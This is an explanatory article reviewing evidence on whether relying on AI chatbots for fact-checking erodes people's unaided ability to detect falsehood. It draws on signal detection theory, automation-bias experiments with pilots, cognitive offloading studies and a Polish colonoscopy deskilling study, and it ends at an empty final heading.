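# Does relying on AI fact-checking weaken people's own ability to detect deception?

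## What it means to be worse at spotting falsehood

In everyday use, AI fact-checking means asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok whether a claim, picture or news story is true. Chatbots answer within seconds, often about claims that no professional fact-checker has reviewed. Researchers have begun to ask whether people who check claims this way for months or years become worse at spotting falsehoods without a chatbot.

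Suppose a woman sees a photograph of a flooded airport terminal and asks a chatbot whether it is real. The chatbot replies that the picture is AI-generated and points to garbled lettering on the departure board. The next day a cousin sends her a photograph of a crowd outside a closed bank, and she decides for herself whether it is real. Is she better or worse at judging it than if she had never asked about the airport?

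She has a corrected belief about one claim, since she now correctly thinks the airport picture is fake. She may also have gained assisted accuracy, meaning that she judges a larger share of pictures correctly with the chatbot's help. Neither shows whether she can judge the bank picture correctly, because the corrected belief is only about the airport picture and she is looking at the bank picture without the chatbot.

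Her unaided accuracy, the share she gets right with no AI help, could fall because she makes less effort or because she loses skill. After an afternoon of ready answers, she may simply look less closely at the next picture. That drop in effort can be short-lived, ending by the next morning or as soon as she has money in that bank. Deskilling is more serious. It is a lasting loss of unaided ability caused by using the aid, measured against what she could have done without ever using it. Nobody can observe that baseline, and her earlier scores can't stand in for it. Forgeries improve, so her score on new fakes might drop over a year even if she had never opened a chatbot. Her score might also rise slightly, but by less than if she had spent the year practicing on her own.

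Automation complacency and automation bias are often confused with deskilling. Automation complacency means checking less carefully because an automatic system is also checking. For example, a woman might skip the caption on a picture because her social media app has a detector for AI images. Automation bias means trusting an automatic system's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. The same woman might notice that the airport in the picture closed years ago, but still accept a chatbot's answer that the picture is genuine. Both terms describe behaviour while the aid is available, and both can apply to someone whose skill is intact.

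Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid to save effort, as people do when they write a shopping list. Whether it leads to deskilling is an empirical question, so the two terms should have distinct meanings. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* uses them as synonyms in an article on a month-long study in which participants' unaided performance fell by 15 percentage points.

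### Scoring a judge of true and false

Suppose a researcher shows the woman a set of photographs, half of them fake, and she catches 70% of the fakes. We can learn little from that figure until we know how often she calls genuine photographs fake, because someone who called every photograph fake would catch 100% of the fakes.

Measuring how well a person spots fake pictures requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of fakes she calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine pictures she calls fake. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) call believing something inaccurate "incorrect acceptance" and doubting something accurate "incorrect rejection".

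Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar operators, combines the two rates. It supposes that each picture gives the viewer some inner impression of fakeness. The impressions are noisy. Fakes produce stronger ones on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the viewer has to set a threshold and call "fake" on everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise:

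d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. A d′ of zero means the viewer cannot tell fakes from genuine pictures. d′ measures discernment, which is how well a person tells true items from false ones, rather than a general tendency to believe or doubt.

The position of the threshold, by contrast, reflects response bias, a general lean towards answering "true" or "false" whatever the item. The usual measure is c, which equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. When correctly answering "fake" counts as a hit, a positive c means reluctance to call things fake.

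Now let the woman take the test again some months later, with three possible results.

| | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures called fake | d′ | c | Correct overall, half fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Later, more trusting | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 | 67.5% |
| Later, less able | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 60% |

In both later results she catches 20 points fewer fakes, which a headline could accurately call a collapse in her fake detection, but only the last row shows a loss of ability, with d′ cut in half. In the middle row, her discernment has hardly changed. She has become less willing to call a picture fake, so she misses more fakes but mislabels fewer genuine pictures.

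The more trusting viewer may even be better off, because a typical news feed isn't half fakes, as the test was. If one picture in ten is fake, she now judges 81.5% of pictures correctly, up from 70% at the start. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fake does compared with a wrongly doubted photograph, which no formula can determine.

The formula assumes that people's impressions of fake and genuine items follow bell curves with equal spread, which is only roughly true of real judgments. It also requires a test that includes both kinds of item. A study that shows people only falsehoods cannot distinguish a loss of discernment from a change of threshold, however many people take part.

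### How much skill there is to lose

People are poor at catching liars. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time with no special aids or training. The judges averaged 54% correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

These results amount to a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. The judges called most statements true, including most of the lies. Bond and DePaulo describe the ability as "nontrivial", with an effect size d of roughly 0.40. This doesn't conflict with the d′ of 0.2, because d measures something different: the average judge's margin over chance relative to the differences between judges. The ability to detect lies can therefore be real and consistent but still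 of little use in deciding whether to believe a particular stranger.

In the typical experiment behind these averages, participants, usually college students, make truthful or deliberately false statements on video, for instance about their attitudes or something they have witnessed, and other participants judge whether they are lying. Accuracy varies little from one setting to another, and *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) adds that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. If the average person scores four points above guessing, an aid that wiped out the skill would lower accuracy by only four points, and most experiments are too small to detect a change of that size.

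The same meta-analysis tested two explanations for why people are so bad at detecting lies. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, or liars may give off too few reliable cues for anyone to use. In the first case, people could in principle learn better cues, and could later lose that skill by relying on AI. In the second, no amount of unaided practice will build much skill, so people give up very little by handing the task to AI.

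Judging news is a different task from judging whether someone is lying. The woman with the bank photograph does not have to read a face. She can look for the original publisher, check the date, or see whether other photographers were in the same street, all skills a person can learn and forget. People also err towards doubt when judging news, whereas they err towards belief when judging liars. Wack and Warren cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay of 67 experimental articles, in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. The 54% figure should therefore not serve as the baseline for headlines or pictures, and a study of AI checking has to measure its own participants' ability before they use the AI.

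### How many people check with AI

Survey estimates range from about 3% to 24% of adults, mostly because their questions differ. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% globally, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of those users, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, say they ask a chatbot to assess the reliability of a news source.

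The Pew Research Center asked 5,273 American adults in October 2026 about the coming midterm elections. About half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that 8%, 71% used a chatbot to check whether a claim about a candidate or an issue was right (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). So nearly 6% of all adults used chatbots to check claims on this one topic in a single election season.

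The highest figure comes from *Views on AI in elections* (2026), for which the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults in March 2026 why they use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Of these, 24% selected fact-checking something they had seen online or heard from someone. The question did not specify a time period, so that figure could include people who had done it only once. Checking with AI is therefore common enough to matter, but still occasional for most people.

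Surveys rely on what people remember doing, but on the social network X requests for AI fact-checks are public, because users can tag the platform's AI assistant, Grok, in a reply to any post and get an answer there. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, that question was the most common message to Grok in the first six months after X integrated it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two. A September 2026 revision, cited by Wack and Warren, lowers the count to 1,555,275.

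In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to sort a random sample of 169,137 exchanges, in all languages, from March to May 2025 by purpose. Verification made up 17.8%. Asking one question doesn't weaken anyone's ability to spot falsehood, and 76.8% of users appeared in the sample only once. Just 1.46% appeared five times or more. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, since a heavy user can turn up only once in a sample, and the data cover the first weeks of a new feature. They also exclude what the same people ask chatbots in private.

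Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a one-in-ten sample of replies on X that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". Nearly 90% of the answered requests concerned the truth of a stated claim. Only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, so the woman with the airport photograph is in a minority, at least there.

Wack and Warren's main finding is that Grok judged 51.4% of the 19,042 posts that received a true-or-false verdict to be true, so about half the posts that people doubted enough to ask about were accurate. This relies on Grok's own judgment, which calls for some caution. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model re-examine a sample, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones among the cases it could resolve. Some requests were mockery rather than doubt, but restricting the data to sincere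 requests raised the share judged true only to 53.2%. These shares exclude mixed verdicts, which made up a fifth of all the posts with an answer.

Even with a generous allowance for error, a large part of what people bring to an AI checker is true information that they are inclined to reject. Helping people trust accurate claims is half of the checker's job. An experiment that counts only the fakes people catch would miss that half and would score a user who learns to dismiss every claim as a success.

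### Whether dependence is a loss at all

Even if the woman's unaided judgment does decline, some philosophers would ask why she should mind. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, so long as she has good reason to think that somebody else has it. His best-known example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole result alone. If physicists cannot know their own findings without trusting one another, a layperson who insists on working everything out for herself will mostly end up with worse beliefs. On this view, the rational choice is to consult a checker that is better than you are.

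Philosophers in the opposing tradition value intellectual autonomy. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant mocks the comfort of letting a book replace one's understanding and a pastor replace one's conscience. For Kant, a person who never uses her own judgment is missing something even if all her beliefs are true. No experiment can refute this view, but it is hard to say how widely it applies, since few people feel diminished by trusting a pharmacist.

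A more practical objection is that dependence can be rational but stays so only under certain conditions. Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher of testimony, argued in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that a hearer should monitor a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. Hardwig's argument needs something similar, because it depends on having good reason to trust the informant.

People who use AI checkers have to choose one, and it is hard to tell which is more accurate. In the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity gave matching evaluations of the same posts only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called true what the other called false. People asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans and people asking Perplexity to be Democrats, so users do not seem to be choosing by accuracy. Professional fact-checkers are an unreliable standard for comparison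 too. In the revised figures that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%.

A user who relies on a chatbot to check facts has to notice when it is wrong. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 same-day news questions in February 2026. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but performance fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. People checking a rumour are fairly likely to ask such questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about AI-generated pictures of Earth, then asked again after publishing its own debunking. The second time, Grok and one Gemini model answered correctly, but two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information.

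The answers also don't always give users much to monitor. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while most of the rest referred to unspecified reports or searches. Many users don't click the links they are given. The Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents across 27 markets use chatbots for news, and that only 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through to the original source.

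Noticing a chatbot's failures is also harder than it sounds. On a true-or-false question, overruling the chatbot improves accuracy only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where users overrule it. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, vague suspicion is not enough. Users have to doubt mostly the one answer in ten that is wrong, which takes their own judgment, or at least the habit of opening the source and reading it. If long use of the chatbot weakens that judgment and habit, users lose their means of telling when to stop trusting it.

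## Autopilots, search engines and satellite navigation

People were supervising machines that are usually right long before AI fact-checking existed. Psychologists have studied pilots with autopilots, students with search engines and drivers with satellite navigation, and they describe two ways an aid can leave people worse off. Complacency makes people miss the aid's mistakes while they are using it. Offloading makes them learn less from the task, which becomes apparent only when the aid is gone. Years of offloading might also erode skills people already had. That is the main worry about AI fact-checking, but there is much less evidence for it than for the other two effects.

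### Missing what the machine misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. The routine caught only some of them, and participants had to catch the rest. Its detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

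After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. But when participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. They therefore still had the skill, but their attention lapsed when they also had to manage steering and fuel and no change in the routine drew it back.

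*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with an automatic aid to people without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

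The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Skitka calls it an omission error when people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other events. Students made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

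Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The abstract of the 1999 paper also says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true for the events the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students responded correctly to 88.7 on average and the unaided students to 83.7. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it did not.

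By those figures, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and subtracted about 0.52 for each event it got wrong, so it would have stopped helping overall once it was wrong on about one event in five. This assumes students would have trusted a less accurate aid just as much, which they might not have.

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka's team tested ways to reduce both kinds of error. Neither fell when students worked in pairs, when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction, or when students were told in training that they must check every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors, presumably because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

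### Why a more reliable aid can be harder to monitor

If the woman with the airport photograph switched to a much better chatbot, she would probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even with the same skill and effort.

Signal detection theory explains why. Say she can tell the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones with a d′ of 2, which is good, and wants to be right as often as possible. The best threshold for overruling the chatbot depends on how often it errs:

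c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

Here p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong, and ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 10%, the best c is about 1.1, and she catches 46% of the wrong answers. If p is 1%, the best c is about 2.3, and she catches only 10%. When errors are this rare, most of her suspicions would be false alarms, so she does best to ignore all but the strongest. She is still better off with the more accurate chatbot, because about 1% of her final judgments are wrong instead of 7%.

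In practice she will also look less often. If opening the sources takes two minutes and the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, she spends an average of 20 minutes checking for each wrong answer she examines. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the average is 200 minutes. Checking less may be sensible for celebrity gossip but a bad idea for medical advice. Calling it complacency assumes she should have checked more, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

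The experiments support this reasoning less directly than people often suppose. Parasuraman and colleagues compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed, and their constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. Skitka found that the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of omission (correlation −0.35) and commission (−0.44) they made. Distrust may have kept these students alert, or students who were already watching closely may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

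On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were correct 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so correcting people's beliefs about an aid's accuracy may not be enough to make them check its instructions.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Flying skills fade too slowly for a single simulator session to show the loss. To study the effects of years of automation, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. They put each pilot in a full simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

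All 16 pilots had trained early in their careers to fly by hand on basic instruments, without an autopilot or a flight director, the display that shows a pilot which control inputs to make. Only two still practiced this at least sometimes, yet the pilots had largely kept the skill. During the arrival phase, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 15% of assignments when flying by hand on basic instruments and on 8% with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

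The pilots did worse at navigation. Airliners have a flight management computer that tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the route. Without it, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing that followed with no significant error. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. None of the 16 ever practiced navigating by beacons alone.

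Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after disabling the alerts that would normally have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
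| False airspeed on all displays | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altitude reading, but five of the 16 did not check the working altimeter elsewhere in the cockpit. All five strayed from their assigned altitude.

These results suggest deskilling but don't establish it. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group that had spent the same years flying without automation, so some of these tasks may always have been hard. They describe an older experiment that gives better evidence of forgetting, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. They had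 lost existing skills, though after not flying at all rather than after flying with automation. The 747 pilots showed the same pattern, which makes lack of practice a likely explanation for their results too.

Pilots' attention while the automation is running may also matter. When an experimenter asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who let it run lose them. But the study had 16 pilots, and it is just as possible that some people are more distractible and navigate worse for that reason.

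Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the three faults no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues think the training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, the pilots had learned to recognise those failures but not to diagnose new ones.

### Saved facts and promised reminders

Research on search engines is mostly about memory. In a 2011 paper in *Science*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people who typed trivia statements into a computer remembered them less well if they expected the computer to save the statements. This became known as the Google effect, popularly understood to mean that search engines are ruining our memories.

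The replication record is mixed, partly because the paper contained four experiments on different questions. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2018, and classes it as failed. That attempt repeated the paper's first experiment, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers and search engines. The result was in the same direction as the original but was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and adding a second round of data made it weaker (p = 0.45). A later replication study of the same claim, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020), did not support it either. Neither replication tested the finding about saved statements, which could hold even if this claim is wrong.

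Schooler and Storm (2021) tested the saving effect and found it only when a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably. The effect disappeared after a practice round in which saving proved unreliable. In a second experiment with a reliable computer, it held across ten topics of trivia. So saving a fact seems to make people remember it less well, but only if they trust the computer to keep it.

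The same thing happens with plans. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, asked 320 students to remember word pairs such as "dune" and "manor". If "dune" later came up during another task, they had to press the space bar and type "manor". Some students had already completed a session in which on-screen reminders always appeared, and had now been led to expect them again with either a 100% or a 50% chance. Students who were certain of getting reminders responded correctly 76% of the time when the reminders appeared. When the reminders unexpectedly failed to appear, students who had been certain of them scored 15%. Those who had expected a 50% chance scored 21%, and those who had never had reminders scored 29%. Each student had only four words to respond to in a session, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

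Dupre and Ball also interrupted the students during the delay to ask what they were thinking about. Students who were sure they would get a reminder were thinking about the word pairs much less often than students who expected none. They had stopped rehearsing, which is reasonable when a reminder is promised, and nothing suggests that their memories had become worse in general.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured a benefit and a drawback of offloading in the same people. Their participants copied patterns of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, but could see only one window at a time. They could memorise much of the pattern in one look, or memorise less and look back more often. For half of the 172 people in the first experiment, the original pattern took two seconds to reappear, which made looking back less attractive.

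People without the delay looked back more and finished each pattern faster, in 49 seconds compared with 55, not counting the time spent waiting. In a surprise test at the end, they put 5.9 out of 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for people with the delay. Between the copying and the surprise test, both groups took two general tests of short-term memory and scored about the same. The people who looked back more had learned less about these patterns, but their ability to remember new things was unharmed.

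In another experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some participants to copy one picture at a time, the most offloading the task allows. They also warned half of the participants that a memory test was coming.

| | Pictures placed correctly in the later test, out of 12 | Seconds per pattern when copying |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, no warning | 4.7 | 42.6 |
| Free to choose, warned | 5.2 | 45.4 |
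| One picture at a time, no warning | 1.8 | 35.4 |
| One picture at a time, warned | 4.2 | 45.4 |

The warning more than doubled the later scores of people who had to offload everything, bringing them close to the scores of those who could choose, but they took ten seconds longer on each pattern. Offloading had freed some mental effort, which people with a reason to learn used for learning. The warning did not fully make up the difference, since people who had to offload everything still recognised slightly fewer of the pictures when the pictures' positions didn't matter.

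More recent experiments find the same effect with written lists. In *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing in children* (2026), children aged 10 and 11 and adults who expected to have a list recalled fewer words without it than people who had relied on memory. They also reported using fewer strategies to memorise the words. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, used a shopping-list task and found that people who rely on a written list remember fewer of the items and take in less about how they relate to one another, such as which ones are fruit.

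Two meta-analyses cover this literature, but neither settles whether offloading damages memory in the long run. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) examines how much aids improve performance on memory tasks. The benefit is larger when people have to use the aid than when they can choose, and aids narrow the differences between people. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, found that people with more prior knowledge are less susceptible to the effects of heavy searching. The people who most need a fact-checker may therefore also retain the least from using it.

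### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation seems to be the closest everyday parallel to long-term use of an AI checker. People use it for years in place of a skill they once exercised themselves, and they sometimes have to manage without it. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people who followed a device paid less attention to their surroundings, remembered the area less well and had more trouble finding their way when the device was unavailable. The immediate effect is that people learn less because they pay less attention, rather than that they lose knowledge they already had. A driver who never looks at the streets of a new town, for example, doesn't learn them in the first place.

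The usual evidence for a more lasting effect is a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, which linked heavy use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory. Deskilling could explain that link, and the study followed some drivers over time, which is the right way to detect it. But that sample was small, and nobody had assigned the drivers to use navigation more or less, so whatever led some of them to rely on it may also have affected their memory. Florean and colleagues cite the study as a warning and describe concerns about long-term harm as "mainly speculative" for now.

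The design of the device may also matter. Florean and colleagues cite research in which navigation aids that help people build a mental map improved their route-finding while preserving their spatial knowledge.

Florean and colleagues' own experiments suggest another reason why people might do badly just after losing an aid. Students planned routes on paper maps, with or without a pen to mark them, and then switched conditions. With a pen, a student can mark every stop and see a good route almost at a glance. Without one, the student has to remember the stops and build the route piece by piece. The researchers predicted that losing the pen would hurt more than gaining it would help, because students would have to abandon an easy method for a harder one. If so, a poor score just after losing an aid might reflect the awkwardness of changing methods, and could improve within a few more maps.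 A researcher who tests people only once, immediately after taking away their chatbot, could easily mistake this for deskilling.

### From cockpits to claims

The findings on memory apply least to fact-checking, because forgetting a fact that takes five seconds to look up is usually a small loss. But people do use remembered facts to spot falsehoods. Someone who recognises that a photograph shows an airport that closed years ago can tell that something is wrong without asking a chatbot. If a person asks a chatbot instead and remembers only that the picture was fake, they have learned nothing that will help them judge the next one.

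The monitoring experiments bear more directly on AI checking. Sharing a fake picture because the platform's detector did not label it is an omission error, and accepting a chatbot's verdict although the linked article contradicts it is a commission error. In one respect the reader's task is harder than the students' was, because they had accurate gauges on the same screen, while she has to find her evidence and decide whether to trust it. She may also never learn that a verdict was wrong. Chatbots do much worse on some questions, particularly those with a false premise, but users who get no feedback will not notice this variation, so it is unlikely to keep them alert.

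In another respect her task is easier, because she can stop and give it her full attention. Parasuraman's participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was all they had to do. Someone who sits down to check one claim before moving her savings is in a similar position, but someone who glances at a chatbot's verdict while scrolling and half-watching television is more like the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel.

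The pilot studies are relevant to reasoning that people no longer practice. The skills that held up worst in the cockpit were keeping track of a situation, cross-checking sources and working out why they disagree. These are close to what a person does when she checks a claim, and a chatbot that returns a verdict does all of this for her. But the pilots had learned these skills to a professional standard before spending most of their careers with automation. Most readers never had such training, so they have less to forget. For them the greater risk may be that they never build the skill. They also use AI checkers far less than pilots use automation. The pilots had logged 73% of their flight time in aircraft with a flight management computer, while most people in the sample of Grok users appeared only once.

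## Colonoscopy with and without AI

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots, so they could not tell whether anyone's performance had declined. Hospitals keep such scores for colonoscopy, and those records have produced the best-known field evidence that experts may detect less on their own after working with AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* news feature by Lenharo (2026), presents a Polish colonoscopy study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study.

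In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large intestine and slowly withdraws it, watching live video for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor removes suspicious growths, and a pathologist examines the tissue. AI detection systems analyse the same video and mark possible growths on the screen.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But nobody knows how many adenomas a patient had, so a falling rate can mean either that doctors are missing more adenomas or that their patients have fewer.

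### A fall of six points

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in November and December 2021. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to adjust. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

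| Colonoscopies without AI help | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, about 1.5 to 10.5). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

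A before-and-after design compares doctors with their own past performance, so differences in skill between doctors don't matter. But it can't separate the effect of AI's arrival from anything else that changed between autumn and winter. Alternating days with and without AI allows a fair test of how much the AI helps on the day, but it doesn't solve this problem, because every doctor was using AI by then and no group went through the same winter without it.

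### What else changed that winter

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) writes that other differences between the two groups probably remained.

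The suspension of Poland's national screening programme on 1 January 2022 is one possible source of such differences. According to Budzyń and colleagues, it freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have tired or rushed the doctors. But the study counts only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the doctors may have been doing fewer screening examinations, so their total workload may have grown much less than the count did. The suspension therefore gives more reason to suspect a change in patients than exhaustion among the doctors.

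Doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the colonoscope, and they see less if they rush. Withdrawal times would help settle whether doctors were rushing, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on them. Both they and Zhou list this as a limitation.

On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without any AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If doctors had searched as carefully as before and the AI had helped as much as in that trial, the rate should have been about 34%. Either the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI on, or the AI helped much less than in the trial, or the winter patients had fewer adenomas to find. The last explanation would account for the fall on both kinds of day without any loss of skill.

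Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in those trials also did worse than usual when the AI was off. A study of American veterans' hospitals partly tests this, because it compared whole facilities that adopted AI with facilities that did not. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose by 4 percentage points at the adopting sites and fell slightly at the others, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Doctors who never had the AI cannot have grown dependent on it, so at least some of the benefit looks real.

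The headline result also depends heavily on a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for two-thirds of that shortfall. Nobody had predicted a difference between men and women, and it may have nothing to do with sex.

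Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high rates to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but not why they fell at all four, since unusually low rates should have risen.

### Do the other outcomes contradict the result?

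Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that neither the average number of adenomas nor the detection of advanced growths showed a statistically significant decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first half of this objection is weak, because the average number of adenomas fell by 20%, almost exactly the same proportion as the detection rate. The drop missed significance because the number varies so much from patient to patient.

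The finding on advanced adenomas is a better argument, since doctors found as many as before. But these are rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. If detection really declined, it was probably mostly for less advanced growths, which matter less to patients in the short run.

Budzyń and colleagues initially told The Hospitalist that the size and spread of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more guarded in their formal reply to critics, published in December 2025. They call the study "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs trials with proper control conditions to find out whether the effect is genuine.

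### Lost skill or a change of habit

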